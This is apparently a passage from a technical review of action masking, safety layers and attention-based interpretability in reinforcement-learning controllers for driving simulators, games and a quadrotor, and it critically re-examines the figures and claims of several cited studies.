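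The paper also reports that unmasked agents chose valid actions less than 15% of the time early in training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 12% to 19% of actions are valid in a typical Craftax state, so an agent choosing at random would do about as well.

After a billion training steps, the unmasked agents had largely caught up. In Craftax, masked agents finished with returns 4% to 13% higher, depending on the network, while in Craftax-Classic the largest network finished with a slightly higher return without a mask. These gaps are much smaller than the 40-to-1 difference in µRTS, but training here was 2,000 times as long, and a random action in Craftax is far more likely to be valid. In MiniHack, where every method eventually solved the task, the mask mainly sped up learning. The largest network reached a return of 1 after 63% of training with a mask and 84% without.

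### A driving mask that slowed learning

Masks do not always speed up learning. Delavari and colleagues compared nine sets of actions in CARLA, a driving simulator, including their mask that permits only small changes of steering. They measured how many training steps each design needed to reach 60% of the highest reward that any design achieved. They then drove the five most promising controllers five times along each of 11 routes. Adding up their success rates gives the last column:

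| Steering choices | Steps to target | Completed runs out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 0.2, within ±0.5 | 1.02 million | 43 |
| Five fixed values from −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.41 million | 35 |
| Changes of up to 0.2, within ±1 | 1.66 million | 20 |
| Eleven values from −0.5 to 0.5, no mask | 1.88 million | 35 |
| The same eleven values with the mask | 2.75 million | 35 |

The masked controller was the slowest of the five to learn and completed exactly as many runs as the same controller without a mask, but it stayed at least as close to the centre of the lane on every type of route. The paper concludes that dynamic masking balances learning speed, precision and generalisation well, but its own figures don't support the claim about learning speed.

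The designs in the first and last rows allow the car almost the same movements. In both, steering can change by at most 0.2 per step and must stay within ±0.5. An action in the first row adjusts the current steering ("turn 0.1 further left"), while an action in the last row sets its value directly ("set the steering to −0.3"). The agent learned 2.7 times as fast with the first design, so how the actions were defined seems to have mattered more than the restriction. The mask in µRTS removed orders that could achieve nothing, whereas most of the steering values removed here would have been usable, if jerky.

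These results are tentative. The paper doesn't report how much they vary across repeated training runs. The controller also always took its most probable action, and most success rates on the groups of four routes are exact multiples of 25%, so repeated drives along a route probably tended to end the same way. That would leave closer to 11 separate trials than 55.

### Switching the mask off

In µRTS, agents trained with a mask lost 16% to 57% of their return when Huang and Ontañón removed it. They still beat every penalty-trained agent on the three larger maps, so they had learned something about harvesting. But on the largest map they picked a square with no valid unit about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 actions, and wasted a turn each time. These errors fit the proof that masked training teaches the network nothing about an action in the states where the mask forbids it.

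Performance collapsed more completely in Zabounidis and colleagues' experiment. In Craftax, agents trained with a mask scored between 30.4 and 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it, for all three kinds of network. In MiniHack, where the masked agents had solved the task almost perfectly, scores fell to between 0.1 and 0.3. However, it is unclear exactly what was tested. The paper mostly describes the test as removing the true masks, but an appendix attributes the failure to the lack of a trained classifier. If the agents ran with masks from an untrained classifier, those masks may have caused some of the collapse by blocking useful actions.

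Yun and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated quadrotor whose safety layer replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres, above the safety rule's 3-metre ceiling. The researchers flew the most accurate of ten trained policies 1,000 times with the layer and 1,000 times without it. They also added the layer to a policy that had trained without it.

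| Policy | Safe flights | Average position error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and flown with the layer | 100% | 0.50 m |
| Trained with the layer, flown without it | 0% | 0.84 m |
| Trained without the layer, flown with it | 100% | about 0.91 m |

Without the layer, the drone rose above the ceiling on every flight, by 0.49 metres on average at the highest point, which is almost exactly how far the loop extends above it. The network seems to have kept steering towards the top of the loop, with only the layer keeping the drone below the ceiling. Training did little to discourage this, because the projection corrected unsafe commands before they could do harm.

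The last row shows that adding the layer after training was enough for safety, as the proof implies, but training with it reduced the position error by about 45%. The test covered only one trained policy and a continuous correction, so the numbers may not apply to a discrete mask. Still, a perfect safety record in training does not show that the layer has become unnecessary.

### Replacing the mask with a prediction

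Zabounidis and colleagues wanted agents that could work where no true mask is available. Their method, feasibility classification, adds an output to the network for each action that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask restricts the agent's actions and provides the labels for the classifier. After training, the agent is allowed any action whose estimate is above 0.5.

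The classifier shares its internal features with the policy, so training it also changes the features available to the policy. The researchers measured this by correlating the network's features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. The correlation was about 0.8 or higher with masking alone and about 0.4 with the classifier. A high correlation means that the network represents the two kinds of state similarly, although a few differing units might be enough to tell them apart. Without a mask or a classifier, the correlation for descending also fell, to about 0.3. The paper calls this a by-product of suppression, but the agent may also have learned some of the difference because it had to discover where descending works.

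Most actions are invalid in any given state, so a classifier can be right most of the time by rejecting nearly everything. A standard remedy, called focal loss, gives less weight to cases that the classifier already gets right with confidence. Zabounidis and colleagues add a second weight for how much an error would change the agent's behaviour:

w(a) = π(a | s) · | log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s) |

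Here π is the policy without a mask, π_true is the policy under the true mask, and π_pred is the policy under the predicted one. The terms resemble those of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The calculation uses −20 as the logit of a forbidden action to keep the logarithms finite. It then scales the weights in each state so that they add up to 1.

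In the invented car, the unmasked probabilities were 0.64 for changing lane and 0.03 for braking. Suppose the classifier makes two mistakes, permitting the lane change and forbidding braking. The lane change then gets more than 90% of the weight and braking about 5%. This is sensible for maximising reward, since the policy hardly ever brakes in that state, but less sensible for safety, because the weight ignores how much harm an error could do. An emergency action that the policy rarely uses would get little weight.

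The scores in Craftax were as follows:

| Network | Never masked | Masked, no classifier, true mask | With classifier, true mask | With classifier, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Largest | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

Replacing true masks with predicted ones lowered the largest network's score from 48.8 to 43.2, or about 11%. The paper reports a drop of only 2% because it compares 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent that never had a mask. If no true mask will be available in operation, training this network without one therefore gives a slightly better final score. Masked training still avoids invalid actions during training and learns faster early on, and the classifier provides a list of supposedly valid actions that people can inspect and correct. The KL-based weights made a large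 difference, since the largest network scored only 21.2 with predicted masks when focal loss was used alone.

The classifier was right 99% of the time, but it makes 43 predictions per decision. If that rate holds across all actions, the classifier makes an error in roughly every second or third decision. Craftax usually treats an invalid action as a wasted turn, so agents can score well despite these errors. The same accuracy would be much harder to accept in a controller where a mistake could move a vehicle or open a valve at the wrong time.

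### Masks that are too strict

A correct mask removes only actions that break a rule. Engineers can also use masks to impose their own ideas about good decisions, and these ideas may be wrong. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, tested such masks on scheduling a car factory's paint shop, managing peak electricity demand and ordering stock. One type of mask permits only actions within a distance M of what a rule of thumb suggests. If M is 0, the policy copies the rule of thumb. Increasing M lets the policy improve on the rule of thumb but also make larger mistakes.

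Masks helped considerably in the paint shop. In the electricity problem, which allows only a limited number of switch-offs, the program never learned to manage the load without one. An untrained program probably uses up its switch-offs before the peak, so it rarely gets to learn from using them when they help. But the researchers also found that overly restrictive masks can worsen results. One of their examples is a rule against producing more than twice the previous period's demand. If that demand was 100 units and a promotion will raise it to 300, the mask limits production to 200 even if the policy predicts the increase accurately.

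A mask cannot cause such a loss if every action it enforces is provably optimal. In *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025), a paint shop stores cars in several lanes and chooses which to release next to minimise colour changes. The paper proves that greedy retrieval, which releases a car of the current colour whenever one is available, is optimal. A mask can therefore enforce this rule without excluding the best achievable schedule. When no car of the current colour is available, the mask permits every action. Engineers rarely have a proof like this for driving or process control.

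Combining masks creates another risk. Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The first permits an action only if both masks permit it, which can leave no action at all. The second applies one mask first and uses the other only if the first forbids nothing. This second method may suit rules of thumb, but it would be dangerous for safety rules. If the first mask forbade accelerating towards a lorry, the program would ignore a second mask that forbade changing lane in front of a van.

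In the driving experiment, the two narrowest sets of actions, with only three steering values each, also gave poor results. Delavari and colleagues think these sets left the car too little room to manoeuvre. But a restriction can also lower the reward because the actions it forbids score higher. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz and others, 2024) compared masks for continuous actions. In one task, ordinary PPO scored slightly higher than the best mask, while almost always acting outside the permitted set. Comparing rewards alone would make the mask look like a mistake, even if the rule behind it was essential.

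### Masks that contain errors

A mask can mistakenly permit an action that breaks the rule or forbid one that the controller needs. Han and colleagues studied programs that learned to read a puzzle board and then applied written rules to it. They directly measured only the first kind of error, as the share of training episodes with a violation. Wrongly forbidden moves would show up only as lower rewards.

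The experiments do show why written rules make a learned mask more reliable. Performance became highly unstable when an ordinary neural network replaced the part of the program that keeps its reading of the board logically consistent. Another test trained two programs on a single forbidden move. Only that move became less likely in the program that learned from penalties, while the program with written rules also became less likely to make three related moves, because the rules connected them.

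None of these experiments introduced the two kinds of error separately at known rates, so they don't show how accurate a mask has to be, or whether wrongly forbidding an action is less dangerous than wrongly allowing one. It usually is in a puzzle, but a car may crash if its mask wrongly forbids braking.

### Perfect masks in games and imperfect ones in plants

Zabounidis and colleagues could write a true mask for Craftax because they could copy the preconditions from the game's code. Descending, for example, requires standing on a ladder and having killed at least eight monsters on that floor, and the program reads both facts exactly from the game's memory. A chemical plant has no such code, so a rule that a valve may open only below a certain pressure depends on an engineer having chosen the right limit and on a gauge that can drift or fail.

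The researchers suggest, but did not test, training the classifier in a simulator, where true masks are easy to obtain, and using its predictions on physical machines. They expect noisy or incomplete labels to make the classifier worse. Their agents also received clean symbolic descriptions of the game, whereas a real controller would have camera images or sensor readings.

Even a rule that engineers can state exactly may take too long to check. In Reboul and colleagues' example of engineering design, checking a single change may require extensive simulation, so working out the whole mask in advance would take too much computation. A designer can wait for the simulation to finish before making the next change, but a car has to choose its next action within a fraction of a second.

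## Attention patterns observed in trained controllers

The easiest way to study an attention layer is to record its weights while the controller runs and compare them with the traffic. This takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes the weights. The recordings suggest that the reward used in training affects which inputs a network attends to. They are much weaker evidence of why a controller made a particular decision, although researchers often present them as explanations of individual decisions.

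### A car at a junction

Leurent and Mercat introduced the design in which only the controlled car supplies a query. They trained this network and two others of about the same size at a junction with up to 15 vehicles, using 120 random seeds for each. A plain network that read a list of vehicles learned to accelerate and often crashed. A network that read a grid map learned to wait until the junction was completely clear. The attention network also slowed down, but it used gaps in the traffic and earned the most reward.

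In the visualisation, a line connects the car to each vehicle, with a width proportional to the attention weight and a colour for each head. One head gave its weight to vehicles coming from the left, the other to vehicles ahead and to the right. Both gave more weight to vehicles likely to hit the car, and the weights tended to grow as those vehicles came closer. In one scene, the car had stopped for a vehicle whose destination was unclear. When that vehicle began to turn right, its weight dropped and the car immediately accelerated.

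The drop in attention weight may not be why the car set off, because the other vehicle's turn changed its content as well as its weight. In another scene, the weight shifts to the car itself once the other traffic has passed. Because the weights must add up to 1, this may mean only that no other vehicle scored highly.

The performance results are averages over all 120 seeds, but the observations about attention come from individual scenes. The paper does not count how often each pattern occurs or check whether the two heads divide the junction the same way when training starts from another seed.

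### Two heads on a motorway

Wan and colleagues added attention to a driving controller to make it easier to interpret. They trained versions with one, two and four attention heads on a simulated three-lane motorway. Each version first imitated an ordinary network without attention and then continued with reinforcement learning. Over 100 test episodes, the attention controllers generally spent more time within a second of a collision than the ordinary network did, and by the researchers' own account, adding attention made the driving riskier. The two-head version travelled furthest without crashing, and the researchers chose it for their analysis.

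The first head's weights varied with the positions of all the neighbouring vehicles, while the second head concentrated on the vehicle directly ahead. In the ten seconds before each lane change, the vehicle ahead in the target lane tended to get more attention weight when it was closer, and that weight also varied more. During one recorded move from the right lane to the middle lane, the weight on the vehicle ahead in the middle lane peaked, while the weight on the vehicle ahead in the right lane fell.

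A careful driver might shift attention in the same way, but the distance plots include only periods that ended in a lane change. The weight may rise just as much when the car draws close to a vehicle in the next lane and stays in its own. If so, the weight reflects distance and does not indicate whether the car is about to change lane. Plotting the same weights for periods without a lane change would test this.

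### What causal discovery infers from the weights

Wan and colleagues wanted evidence of causes as well as correlations, so they applied causal discovery, which tries to infer from observations alone which variables affect which. They used an algorithm from Rohekar, Nisimov and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders*. It starts with a graph that links every pair of variables and deletes a link if the two variables turn out to be independent once it accounts for some of the others. One test of this is the partial correlation, which for variables x and y, given z, is

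ρ(x, y given z) = (ρ_xy − ρ_xz ρ_yz) / √((1 − ρ_xz²)(1 − ρ_yz²))

Suppose the car's speed and the van's speed each have a correlation of 0.8 with the lorry's speed, and a correlation of 0.64 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. The lorry's speed accounts for all of the correlation between the car and the van, so the algorithm deletes the link between them.

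The algorithm then adds arrows where the tests determine a direction, which they often don't. For example, the tests give the same results whether the lorry affects both the car and the van, or the car affects the lorry and the lorry affects the van. The output therefore represents a class of possible graphs, with a circle at each end of a link whose direction the data cannot determine.

The method allows for hidden common causes but makes two other assumptions. The causal Markov assumption is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. The faithfulness assumption, which is unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations, is that variables never appear independent just because two influences happen to cancel.

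Wan and colleagues applied the algorithm to the matrix of attention weights, A, using AAᵀ as the covariance matrix. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) justify this step in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*. An attention layer's output is AV, so its covariance is A C Aᵀ, where C is the covariance of the values V. If the values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C is the identity matrix and the result is AAᵀ. Their theorem concerns the deepest layer of a transformer in which every input has its own query and an output that uniquely represents it. It also assumes that a causal process generated each input sequence, and the derivation treats that process as linear with Gaussian noise.

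The motorway controller does not meet these conditions. Its only query comes from the car, so at each moment a head produces one row of seven weights, and AAᵀ is a single number. To relate the seven vehicles to one another, the researchers had to combine weights from many moments. They describe aggregating them over ten seconds but do not explain how this produces the required matrix. A matrix built that way would show which weights rise and fall together, which the theorem does not cover. Because the weights add up to 1, an increase in one vehicle's weight must reduce the combined weight of the others, even if the vehicles have no effect on each other.

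Before a left lane change, the resulting graphs link the car to the vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane. Before a right lane change, they link it mainly to the vehicle ahead in the right lane. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs also contain spurious links between other vehicles. They repeated the analysis using three moments five seconds apart and again found links to the vehicles in the target lane. They explain the circles in the graphs inconsistently, first as undetermined and later as showing no causal relation.

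The graph has a node for each vehicle but none for the car's steering or throttle, so even if it were correct, it would not support the paper's conclusion that the car's action depends on these vehicles.

### Three controllers with different rewards

In *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) asked whether the reward used in training changes which inputs a network attends to. Recorded attention weights are better suited to answering this question than to explaining why a controller acted, because the question is about the weights. They compared three controllers on driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recordings of real traffic.

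All three use a Perceiver encoder, which compresses a long input into a short list of vectors. The input consists of 280 tokens, each a vector describing one item:

- 200 points on the road
- 40 tokens for the eight nearest road users at five moments
- 25 for five traffic lights at five moments
- 10 waypoints on the planned route
- 5 for the car itself at five moments

The queries come from 16 vectors learned during training, whereas in Leurent and Mercat's design they come from the car. The researchers averaged the first attention layer's weights over heads and queries, then summed them within each category. The resulting percentages describe what enters the encoder, before four more attention layers mix the information.

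Every controller lost 1 point of reward for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light. The basic controller's reward had no other terms.

| Controller | Additional reward terms | Scenarios | Attention to route | Attention to road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | +0.2 for progress, −0.2 for leaving the route | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | the minimal terms, +0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding, up to −0.2 for nearing a collision | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |

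The last penalty is 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5). TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds until the car would hit something if everyone kept their current velocity. At a TTC of 0.75 seconds, the penalty is 0.1.

If attention were spread equally over all the tokens, the ten waypoints would get 3.6% of it. The minimal controller gave them 33.5%, more than nine times that share, while the basic controller, which earned nothing for following the route, gave them only twice that share. This is good evidence that the weights reflect something about training. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also say that route attention tracks the navigation reward. But the complete controller gave the waypoints only 16.4%, and its navigation terms are identical to the minimal controller's, so those terms cannot explain the difference between the two. The cause may be one or more of the three terms added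 to the complete reward.

It may also be chance. The attention figures come from one trained network per reward, all with the same initial seed, so nobody knows how much they would vary if training were repeated. The basic controller's 7.1% is especially uncertain because it comes from 157 moments in three scenarios. Two of the three ended in crashes, but this type of controller averaged 96.7% accuracy on the full validation set, so the scenarios were probably not typical.

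### Correlation within and across episodes

The study also tested whether attention to other road users increases with danger. It defines risk as 1 − TTC/3, limited to the range 0 to 1, where TTC is the shortest time to collision with any road user, in seconds. The invented car, travelling at 20 m/s and 42 metres from a stationary lorry, has a TTC of 2.1 seconds and a risk of 0.3.

Each episode lasted up to eight seconds, with ten measurements per second. For each one, the researchers computed the rank correlation between risk and attention to other road users. They excluded 19 of the complete controller's 50 episodes because risk barely changed in them, then averaged the other 31 correlations using Fisher's method:

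1. Convert each correlation ρ to z = arctanh(ρ).
2. Average the z values.
3. Convert the average back with tanh.

The conversion is useful because correlations cannot exceed 1 and bunch up near that limit. It stretches the ends of the scale so that sampling errors are about equally large everywhere. For correlations of 0.9 and 0.1, the z values are 1.47 and 0.10. Their average, 0.79, converts back to a correlation of 0.66, whereas the ordinary average of the two correlations is 0.5.

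The average within episodes was +0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.44. When the researchers pooled all 3,676 measurements from the 50 episodes, the correlation was only +0.09. An invented example shows how pooling can mislead:

| Episode | Risk at three moments | Attention to other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet road | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Busy junction | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2%, 3%, 4% |

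Within each episode, attention to road users rises whenever risk does, so the rank correlation is +1. Pooling the six measurements gives −0.54, because risk is higher throughout the junction episode but attention to road users is lower. The junction's complicated layout may take up a larger share of the attention.

Pooling explains only part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.09, because the smaller figure also includes the 19 episodes with little change in risk. The pooled figure is still the relevant one for some purposes. For example, an alarm that sounded whenever attention to road users passed a fixed threshold would have to work on both quiet roads and busy junctions, and a correlation of 0.09 suggests that it would work badly.

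The average correlation of 0.29 also hides large differences between episodes. In the 16 episodes with correlations above 0.3, the average was 0.52, which implies an average of about zero in the other 15. Five episodes had negative correlations. In the 16 strongest episodes, attention to road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The paper gives a very small p-value for this increase, but the researchers had selected these episodes because attention rose with risk. Measurements a tenth of a second apart are also nearly identical, which makes correlations in single episodes look more certain than they are.

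The researchers checked whether risky moments simply had more road users nearby. Controlling for the number of road users reduced the correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247. They did not control for distance. A short time to collision often means that another vehicle is close, so a network that gave more weight to close vehicles, dangerous or not, could produce a similar correlation.

### Attention in calm traffic and in crashes

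Benabdelouahad and colleagues also found what they call a vigilance prior, in which the complete controller assigns more attention to road users than the minimal controller does, even when risk is low. They attribute this to the penalty for nearing a collision. The complete controller assigned more attention to road users in 16 of the 26 episodes that allowed a comparison, by 151% on average, but that average excludes the ten episodes in which the difference was absent or reversed. If each controller were equally likely to assign more, the complete controller would do so in at least 16 of 26 episodes about one time in six. Some of the percentages are also large because the starting share was small. The largest, 564%, is a rise from 0.6% to 4.2% of attention.

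The comparison has another weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The two controllers drive differently, so they soon face different traffic even when they start from the same scene. Showing both networks the same recorded scenes would solve this.

In five episodes, attention to road users rose with risk in the complete controller and fell with risk in the minimal one. In one of these episodes, the correlations were +0.61 and −0.39, respectively. The researchers suggest that the minimal controller was attending to the road to plan a way around the danger, a reasonable hypothesis that they did not test.

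More attention to danger did not mean safer driving in these scenarios. Eight of the complete controller's 50 runs ended early because the car collided or left the road, while none of the minimal controller's did. In the only scenario where the paper compares all three controllers, the basic controller had the highest correlation between risk and attention (+0.99), but it crashed. Risk rises steadily before a crash, which may partly explain the high correlation. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say that they are studying what the network represents and that they do not claim attention explains its decisions.

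### How saliency develops during training

Beylier and colleagues tracked what they call attention throughout training, but their game-playing networks have no attention layers. They used relevance propagation, a saliency method. They traced the output back to the last hidden layer and kept the units that account for 90% of the relevance. They then traced those units back to the pixels, added up the relevance of the pixels in each object, and averaged over 50 images. Because they used the same images throughout training, any change in this saliency profile must come from the network, not the scenes it encounters.

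In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The researchers trained controllers with four algorithms, two that use policy gradients and two that estimate returns. In all four, relevance shifted to the ball and paddle early in training, before scores improved noticeably. Later, bricks had about 60% of the relevance in the controllers that estimate returns and about 20% in those that use policy gradients.

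This suggested that the controllers that estimate returns depended more than the others on the appearance of the bricks, so the researchers changed the bricks' colour. Those controllers then performed far worse, while the others were almost unaffected. Changing the score display and the wall did not measurably affect any controller. Unlike the scores in the normal game, the profile had correctly indicated which controllers would be vulnerable.

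Two modified versions of Pong added a second ball. In one, this ball was a distraction that earned nothing. In the other, the controller gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. Relevance concentrated on the original ball in the first version and on the added ball in the second. The added ball kept some relevance even when it was worthless.

The researchers then gave 20 trained controllers from each version 100 trials in which they had to choose between the balls. The controllers most often played the ball with more relevance, and those trained with the worthless ball still sometimes played it. Swapping the balls' colours during training did not change which ball had more relevance. The choice trials link the profile to behaviour less directly than the Breakout test does, because the reward could have shaped both the profile and the choice of ball.

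A third check used a simulated arm that had to press the correct button. Its controller relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and it could learn where they were. When the researchers trained new controllers with moving buttons, the buttons gained relevance. This supports their interpretation but doesn't show that the original controllers ignored the buttons. Running the original controllers with moved buttons would have tested that directly.

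The percentages depend heavily on the saliency method. In Pong, the three alternative methods placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed more on the objects. The main comparisons were more consistent across methods. All four methods showed that the controllers that estimate returns relied strongly on the bricks in Breakout, and all four showed the same preferences between the balls in Pong.

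### From a pattern to a test

Attention maps can reveal possible faults that don't show up in a controller's score. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, compared maps from game-playing controllers on training levels and unseen levels. In a game of dodgeball, one controller gave weight to parts of the level's structure, which could help it recognise a familiar level instead of learning to play. Its average return was 29% lower on unseen levels. The researchers' own design removes most of the links between inputs inside the attention layers. Its attention stayed near the player, and its return was 17% lower on unseen levels. These results are consistent with the first controller memorising levels, but the maps are a few illustrative pictures. The new design also scored better on familiar levels, so avoiding memorisation may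 not be its only advantage.

Researchers rarely test such suspicions. Beylier and colleagues cite a finding by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of interpretability claims. The Breakout study shows why testing is worthwhile, since it turned a pattern in the saliency profile into a prediction that could have failed.

Recorded attention weights can show that a reward led a driving controller's network to give weight to the route, or that the network gives surprisingly little weight to cyclists, but not that an attended object changed the action. For example, the attention weight on a lorry and the braking can rise together because both depend on the distance to the lorry. Only a test that changes the scene, such as removing the lorry, can rule that out.

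## Tests that intervene on the scene

Researchers rarely run tests of this kind. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing controllers from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only 3 of the 46 had further experimental support, which is the source of the 7% that Beylier and colleagues cite. None of the nine claims that relied on attention had such support.

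### Turning a picture into a claim that can fail

Mott and colleagues made one of the nine claims when they wrote that their program had learned to place "trip-wires" on both sides of its ship in Space Invaders, and that it dodged as soon as a bullet crossed one. Anyone with an editable copy of the game could check this by firing some bullets across a trip-wire and others just short of it. Some claims can't be tested even this way. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a program playing Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues found it unclear how anyone could show that to be false.

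They recommend a fixed form for such claims:

{objects} are salient → the controller has learned {representation} → {behaviour}

For the invented car, the claim might be that the lorry's high attention weight shows that the network has learned to recognise slow vehicles in its own lane, and that this is why the car brakes behind them. The claim is testable because what the network has supposedly learned should also affect how the car behaves in new scenes. A slow bus in the lorry's place should make the car brake just as hard, and a lorry on the opposite carriageway should make no difference.

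Testing these consequences means editing the scene, and Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of edit:

| Kind of edit | What changes | Example in a game | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | The image, but not the state of the game | Blurring a patch of the screen | Greying out part of the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | The state, but not the concept in the claim | Mirroring the board | Putting a slow bus in the lorry's place |
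| Fat-hand | The state and, by accident, something else that matters | Moving the player to a new position | Moving the lorry into the left lane |

The last example is fat-handed because the lorry would then be in the van's way, and the van might swerve right, giving the car a good reason to brake. Most saliency methods use distortions, which can produce images that would never appear in the game. A network's response to such an image may be weak evidence of how it plays.

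### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, a controller that knocks a narrow gap through the bricks can send the ball through it and hit the top rows from behind. Saliency maps often light up around the gap, and researchers have inferred that controllers learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this on one trained network:

1. They put the claim in the standard form. The bricks are salient, so the network has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.
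2. They derived a prediction. A tunnel is still a tunnel if it is further to the left or right, so its saliency should stay about the same.
3. They shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways in the game's internal state and let the game redraw the screen.
4. They averaged the saliency in a box around the tunnel after each shift. It was lower when the bricks moved left and higher when they moved right.
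5. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well. The saliency still did not follow the tunnel.

The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so the general claim fails for this network. But the test compared saliency maps and did not measure where the ball went, so the controller may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

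Atrey and colleagues measured behaviour in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. They froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The controller earned less by varying amounts, usually because its character died sooner, which showed that it depended on the displayed score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, so the saliency map gave little indication of whether the score was helping or harming the controller's play.

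They also had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. For the enemy with the statistically clearest pattern, the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.28 over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation shrank to −0.03. Leurent and Mercat had a similar impression of their attention weights, which tended to grow as other vehicles approached, but they did not move the vehicles to check. The Amidar result doesn't settle that case, because the saliency experiments all used networks without attention layers.

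Interventions can also distinguish controllers that behave the same in ordinary use. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained two reinforcement learning agents to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. In the first agent's training, the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which end had the reward. The second agent trained on every combination of floor and reward location. In mazes where the floor still matched the reward, both agents went the right way about 99% of the time. The researchers then moved the reward at random without changing the floor. When the reward was on the left, the second agent went left with probability 0.996, and the first with probability 0.536. The first agent had been following the floor. More runs in the original mazes could not have shown this, because the floor there always matched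 the reward.

### Removing each object from 80,000 scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, applied a removal test to attention weights in more than 80,000 simulated driving scenes. The planner they used came from *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025). It is a transformer with eight attention layers of eight heads each. Its input lists the position, heading and class of every nearby object, along with the road layout, speed limit and route. It outputs a planned path of 20 points a metre apart and eight future positions a quarter of a second apart. The third and fourth of these positions set the planned speed.

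For each scene, the researchers recorded the planned speed and path, deleted one object, ran the planner again with everything else unchanged, and then repeated this for every other object. They defined an object's relevance as

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

Δv is the change in planned speed. ADE, the average displacement error, is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. If deleting the lorry raises the planned speed from 12 to 15 m/s and shifts the path by 0.3 metres on average, R is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the lorry is relevant.

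The divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output depends slightly on the arbitrary order in which the program lists the objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the output varied when only the order changed, and set each floor at the 99th percentile of that variation.

They then computed each object's attention score in three ways, using last-layer weights, the sum over layers, and rollout. For each method, they ranked the scores from highest to lowest and found the first that was more than β times the next. That object and all those above it counted as flagged by that method. For example, if the scores are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.09 and β is 1.1, the method flags only the first object, because 0.40 is 1.33 times 0.30. With β at 2, it flags the first two, and with β at 4, it flags none.

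Recall is the share of relevant objects that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant. The table shows the best results for the sum method, with recall measured at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2:

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Junction, one lane each way | Junction, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
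| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On a straight single-lane road, attention almost always found the one object that mattered, usually the vehicle ahead. At junctions it missed a single relevant object in about one scene in seven. In one of the researchers' examples, the method flagged a vehicle leaving the junction in front of the car and missed another crossing the car's path.

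The 48% recall figures are better than they look, because at β = 1.1 the method stops at the first drop of any size and so probably flags only one object in most scenes. If it always flagged one, recall with two relevant objects could not exceed 50%, and 48% would mean that the flagged object was relevant about 96% of the time. This cut-off misses the second relevant object, and we can't tell from the recall figures whether that object ranked second or tenth.

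The precision figures also depend on the mix of scenes. Recall covers only scenes with at least one relevant object, but precision also covers scenes with none, where any flagged object is a false alarm. If 30% of the scenes on some type of road contained a relevant object, precision with one flagged object per scene could be at most 30%. The paper does not report that share, or how well a random choice would have done. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute the higher precision at junctions to the larger number of possible conflicts there. The false alarms would still mislead someone looking at a picture of the weights, since some vehicle always has the highest weight, even when none is relevant.

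### Last layer, sum and rollout

Last-layer weights had the lowest recall and precision at every value of β, probably because they don't reflect the information that the positions producing the plan have already collected in seven earlier layers.

Neither of the other two methods was better overall. Rollout multiplies weights from layer to layer, so an object needs attention in several layers to score highly. This gives fewer false alarms, but misses objects that affect the plan through only a few heads. The sum method catches more of these objects because one high weight can raise an object's total, but for the same reason it flags irrelevant objects with a high weight somewhere.

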